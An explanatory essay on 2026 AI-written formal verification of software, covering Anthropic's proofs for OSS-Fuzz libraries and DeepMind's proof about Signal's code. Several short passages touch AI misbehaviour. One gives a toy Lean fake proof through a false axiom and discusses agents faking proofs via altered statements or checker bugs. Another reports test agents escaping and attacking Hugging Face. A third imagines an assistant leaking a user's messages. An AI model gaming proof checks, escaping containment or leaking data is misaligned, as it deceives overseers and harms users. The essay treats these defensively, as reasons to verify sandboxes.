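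### How a random test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, the start-up that Jason Gross co-founded. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which other programs reuse for jobs such as reading images or unpacking files.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on partly random input to find crashes. To fuzz a library, somebody first writes a small test program, called a harness, that passes a string of bytes to part of the library. The harness already contains much of what a theorem needs, because it fixes which code runs on which kind of input. Anthropic and Theorem only had to extend the claim from the inputs that had been tried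 to every input.

Suppose a library reads files made of records. Each record starts with a byte n that gives its length, and n bytes of data follow. The harness might run this:

```
pos = 0
while pos < length:
    n = input[pos]
    if pos + 1 + n > length: exit normally
    read bytes pos+1 to pos+n
    pos = pos + 1 + n
exit normally
```

The theorem about it would be:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
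    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory error or failed assertion
```

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs. A fuzzer running a million tests a second would try about 3 × 10¹³ of them in a year.

The proof uses the invariant that `pos` is never greater than `length` at the start of each round of the loop. This holds at the beginning, when `pos` is 0. In each round, the `if` line makes sure that the whole record lies inside the file, so the program reads only bytes that exist, and the new `pos` is still no greater than `length`. The loop has to end because `pos` grows by at least one every round. If `pos` is a 32-bit number, a file of more than about 4 GB could make it wrap round to zero, but the size limit keeps files under 64 MB.

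If the programmer had forgotten the `if` line, the proof would fail at that step. Given a file containing only the byte 5, the program would try to read five more bytes that aren't there, and working out why the step fails would reveal this bug. In some of the libraries, Claude had to fix such mistakes before it could prove anything. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

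Theorem calls this approach a task-level specification generator. People decide once how to turn a kind of task into a specification, and a program then applies that rule to as many tasks as they like. The human effort is the same for ten theorems as for ten thousand, but every theorem has the same rather modest content.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET reports that they are written in Rocq and that a program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

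### What "no crash" leaves out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 fuzz-test harnesses, about two per library, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. RISC-V is an open chip design that is simpler than the ones in most computers. The proofs don't cover functions that no harness calls.

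A program can also satisfy the theorem and be useless. A library for unpacking files could return an empty file every time and never crash. Some harnesses include an assertion to guard against this, for example that compressing data and then unpacking it gives back the original. A failed assertion counts as a failure, so a proof about such a harness also shows that the asserted property holds for every input.

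According to OpenNET, Claude also proved a stronger theorem about one program, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for the format. That theorem needed its own specification, and the existing standard made it possible to write one.

Many programs have no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which the same team published six weeks later, deals with bugs that break a program's unwritten rules, such as a website that lets one customer open another's invoice. These bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Nobody could state the invoice rule as a theorem before recognizing it as a rule, so this kind of security work still depended on a model's judgment.

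### Google DeepMind's proof about Signal

Google DeepMind proved much more about a single piece of software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the reference code for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the protocol, but the proof doesn't cover WhatsApp's software.

Two of the guarantees show what kind of statement the researchers had to formalize. In simplified form, two phones share a secret key k₁ and keep replacing it, using a function H that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

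```
k₂ = H(k₁)
k₃ = H(k₂)
k₄ = H(k₃, fresh secret)
```

Each phone deletes the old key after every step. A thief who copies k₃ cannot compute k₂ or k₁ from it, so earlier messages stay private, which is called forward secrecy. The thief could compute the next key if it depended only on k₃, so the phones occasionally mix in a new secret that the thief doesn't have. This makes later messages private again, which is called post-compromise security.

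Most earlier proofs about protocols like Signal covered only the design. A programmer can still make mistakes when implementing a correct design, such as forgetting to delete a key. The DeepMind researchers therefore compiled the code for 64-bit ARM processors and reasoned about the resulting machine instructions. They describe their proofs as the first to connect protocol guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

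According to the company's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), people and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on a Gemini model then wrote the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Finally, the agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to recheck. The project took four weeks.

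The short description accompanying Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) gives the proof's length as over three million lines, but the passage Schneier quotes from the same announcement gives it as over six million. The technical paper has the most precise figure, about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

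### Perfect and imperfect cryptography

The theorems are of two kinds, which make different assumptions about encryption. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. The attacker controls the network and can read, drop, repeat or alter any message, but cannot learn anything about encrypted contents without the key. This assumption is convenient for finding mistakes in how the parts of a protocol fit together, but it is unrealistic about the parts themselves.

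A computational proof covers any attacking program that runs in a reasonable time, and it allows for the chance that the program gets lucky. It shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, so if that is extremely unlikely, breaking the protocol is too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says that the team's computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial key exchange against a future attacker with a quantum computer. That guarantee therefore assumes perfect cryptography, although quantum computers are a worry because they might break some of the building blocks.

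DeepMind found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined. To test whether its method could detect flaws, the team took two old bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into test versions of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic theorems. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem would have been, since a prover can fail because the theorem is hard. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

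The theorems apply to a small command-line program built around libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists ten of them and much that they don't cover: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, using one account on several devices, and key generation. Leaving out key generation matters because the rest of the protocol relies on unpredictable keys. If a faulty phone always picked the same key, every theorem about the protocol would still be true, but anyone who knew the key could read the messages.

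### Choosing what to prove

The proofs are too long for a person to read. At an assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, reading all 6.5 million lines would take one person over 16 years of full-time work. The 26,000 trusted lines would take 130 hours, or a little over three weeks. The arrangement makes sense only if people read those trusted lines carefully.

A mistake in a specification is easy to miss because it often makes the proof easier. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes an exception on his Xena blog. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on long definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He argues that the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A wrongly defined group would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem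 false.

Security theorems don't have this protection. If someone accidentally writes that messages are private as long as nobody attacks, the theorem is true and almost trivial to prove. Reintroducing old bugs can help reveal this kind of mistake, because a specification that is too weak will let some of them through.

One way to avoid writing a new specification is to use an old program instead. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Harmonic's Aristotle proved that a faster version of a library for arithmetic with very large numbers was equivalent to the original, after fixing bugs in it. Anthropic similarly used existing harnesses. Both approaches work well for software that people already understand, but they carry over any gaps in the original program or harness.

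*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful check in Lean doesn't show that an AI agent kept the intended statement, avoided looking up the answer, or submitted the same file that people later reviewed. Its system runs the agent in an isolated environment, then checks what the finished proof depends on. AlphaProof Code guards against changes to the statement in a similar way, by fixing the approved specification before the prover agents start.

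### Modelling the machine

Both labs proved theorems about compiled programs, so their proofs do not rely on a large assumption, that the compiler is correct. Programmers write in languages such as C or Rust, and a compiler translates their code into machine instructions. A proof about the original code holds for those instructions only if the compiler translates it correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that working with machine code lets researchers cover many programming languages, because they need only one description of the processor.

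That description can be wrong or incomplete. Leip's project deals with x86, the design used in most servers and many laptops, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Anthropic chose RISC-V for its 123 libraries, so its theorems don't directly cover the versions that most people run. A compiler produces different instructions for each design, and a programmer's mistake could in principle be harmless on one and serious on another. DeepMind modelled ARM, the design used in nearly all phones, but compiled the program for Linux.

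Some attacks exploit details that such models usually omit. Suppose a program compares a secret code with a guess one character at a time and stops at the first difference. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure that time precisely can work out the code character by character. A model that includes only the contents of memory and the processor's registers doesn't include time, so a proof based on it can't rule this attack out. DeepMind excluded such leaks, known as side channels, from the scope of its theorems.

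### When the checker is wrong

Lean allows users to add assumptions, called axioms. Here is a fake proof that Signal is secure, with the definitions left out:

```
axiom shortcut : False
theorem signal_secure : Secure signal := shortcut.elim
```

The first line assumes a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem. But Lean also has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a reviewer who runs it will see `shortcut`. A system for checking AI-written proofs therefore needs to check the axioms as well as whether Lean accepts the proof.

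A bug in the kernel can be worse. If it lets someone prove `False` with no extra axiom, they could in principle fake a proof of any theorem, including all ten about Signal, and the axiom list would show nothing wrong. Logicians call this a soundness bug, and Lean's developers published a post-mortem on one in August 2026.

It is unlikely that an agent exploited a kernel flaw, because it would have had to find the flaw and hide its use somewhere in millions of lines. Checking a proof with several kernels lowers the risk further, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's software proofs are in Rocq, so Lean's bug doesn't affect them, but Rocq has had serious bugs too, and its developers keep a list of those they have fixed.

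People also need to be able to run the check. After confirming that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, Buzzard checks whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in an isolated environment, in case the code did something harmful, and his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and it compiled there. Most outsiders don't have a similar machine, so they have to take somebody else's word that a proof of this size compiles.

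### Which teams did the work

The two projects used similar technology but sat in quite different parts of their labs.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 22 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Host | Frontier Red Team, with an outside start-up | Google DeepMind's theorem-proving researchers, with colleagues at Google |
| Declared aim | Defence against cyberattacks, now that AI easily finds and exploits bugs | Correct and secure software |
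| Subject | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | One program built on Signal's library |
| Main guarantee | No crashes or memory errors | Privacy and authenticity of messages |
| Proof | 180 million lines of Rocq | 6.5 million lines of Lean |

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what dangerous things the company's models could do or help people do, including hacking. Anthropic justified the project by arguing that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Attacks carried out with AI are a form of harm from AI systems, so by its stated aim the project was safety research.

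Several of the people had also worked on AI safety. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of Anthropic's listed authors, had led the attempt to prove facts about very small transformers. Another, Aengus Lynch, was first author of a 2025 study in which AI models used blackmail in fictional scenarios. Nicholas Carlini is best known for breaking defences against adversarial examples. They worked with verification specialists such as Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT, who had built file systems with machine-checked proofs.

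AlphaProof Code came out of DeepMind's existing theorem-proving work. Swarat Chaudhuri, Anton Kovsharov and Pushmeet Kohli had all worked on AlphaProof Nexus. Their new colleagues included Tej Chajed, whose doctorate Zeldovich had co-supervised, and the cryptographer Jonathan Katz. The paper starts from the old problem of making software correct and mentions AI mainly as a tool for finding bugs and writing proofs. Kohli had once run a team that treated proofs about neural networks as safety work, so he had by now overseen formal verification as both safety research and capability research.

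The accident explanation predicts this difference between the labs. Much the same kind of proof work went to a security team at one lab, which had found a partner with the right skills, and to an existing theorem-proving team at another. The incentives explanation accounts for the timing better. Anthropic said it was responding to a threat that AI had recently made worse, but the cost of proof fell in the same period, so it's hard to say which change prompted the work.

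OpenAI's published security work took a different approach. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Aardvark, an agent OpenAI introduced in 2025, as an example of AI that finds bugs so that people can fix them. The Lean code OpenAI released with its 722 manuscripts was about mathematics.

### Signal as an AI safety project

Like DeepMind, the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Max Tegmark leads, wanted to verify Signal in Lean. It had planned a project called Signal Shot that would begin with the same protocols and mathematical models of their attackers. Runtime Verification, a company that planned to take part, says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that the foundation was funding a machine-checked proof of Signal's whole messaging software.

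Tegmark sees such a project as part of the plan he and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023, in which people rely on checked proofs because they can't rely on the AI. AlphaProof Code is a modest version of that arrangement, but DeepMind presented it as a way to make software secure.

So whether a proof about Signal counts as AI safety research seems to depend on who commissions it. Securing software is still different from aligning a model. Suppose a user lets an AI assistant read their Signal messages so that it can draft replies, and it forwards them to a stranger. The theorems still hold, because Signal delivered the messages privately to the user's phone and the leak happened afterwards. Commenters on Schneier's post made the same point about spyware on phones. Preventing the leak would require either aligning the assistant so that it doesn't try to forward the messages or using another program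 to stop it.

Proofs can help secure the software that contains an agent. When agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the weak point was ordinary software. A lab could now try to prove that an agent's isolated environment blocks all unapproved requests to the internet, much as it could prove that a tool writes only to one folder. This would limit the damage a misaligned model could do, even though nobody can write a specification for its goals.

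The 2026 projects come close to this in places. Anthropic's project applied a verification tool called Verus to an interpreter for part of the Python language. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, and AI agents often run code through one. A verified interpreter could become one component of a secure environment for agents. Fonseca also describes the start-up SF-Tensor, which is writing a formal description of the language that Nvidia's chips use, to prove that the small programs they run are correct. AI training consists largely of such programs. A proof would show that their arithmetic is right, regardless of what the model learns from it.

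Sandboxes and monitors would be a better test of the labs' motives than Signal or libexpat. Their rules are fairly easy to state, AI can now write the proofs, and the main benefit is protection from the lab's own models. If labs verify them, that would suggest practical obstacles had held back proof-based safety work. If labs verify only software that customers and the public already worry about, incentives would look more important. Either way, the evidence may remain limited, because a lab has good reason not to publish the exact design of the barriers around its most capable models.
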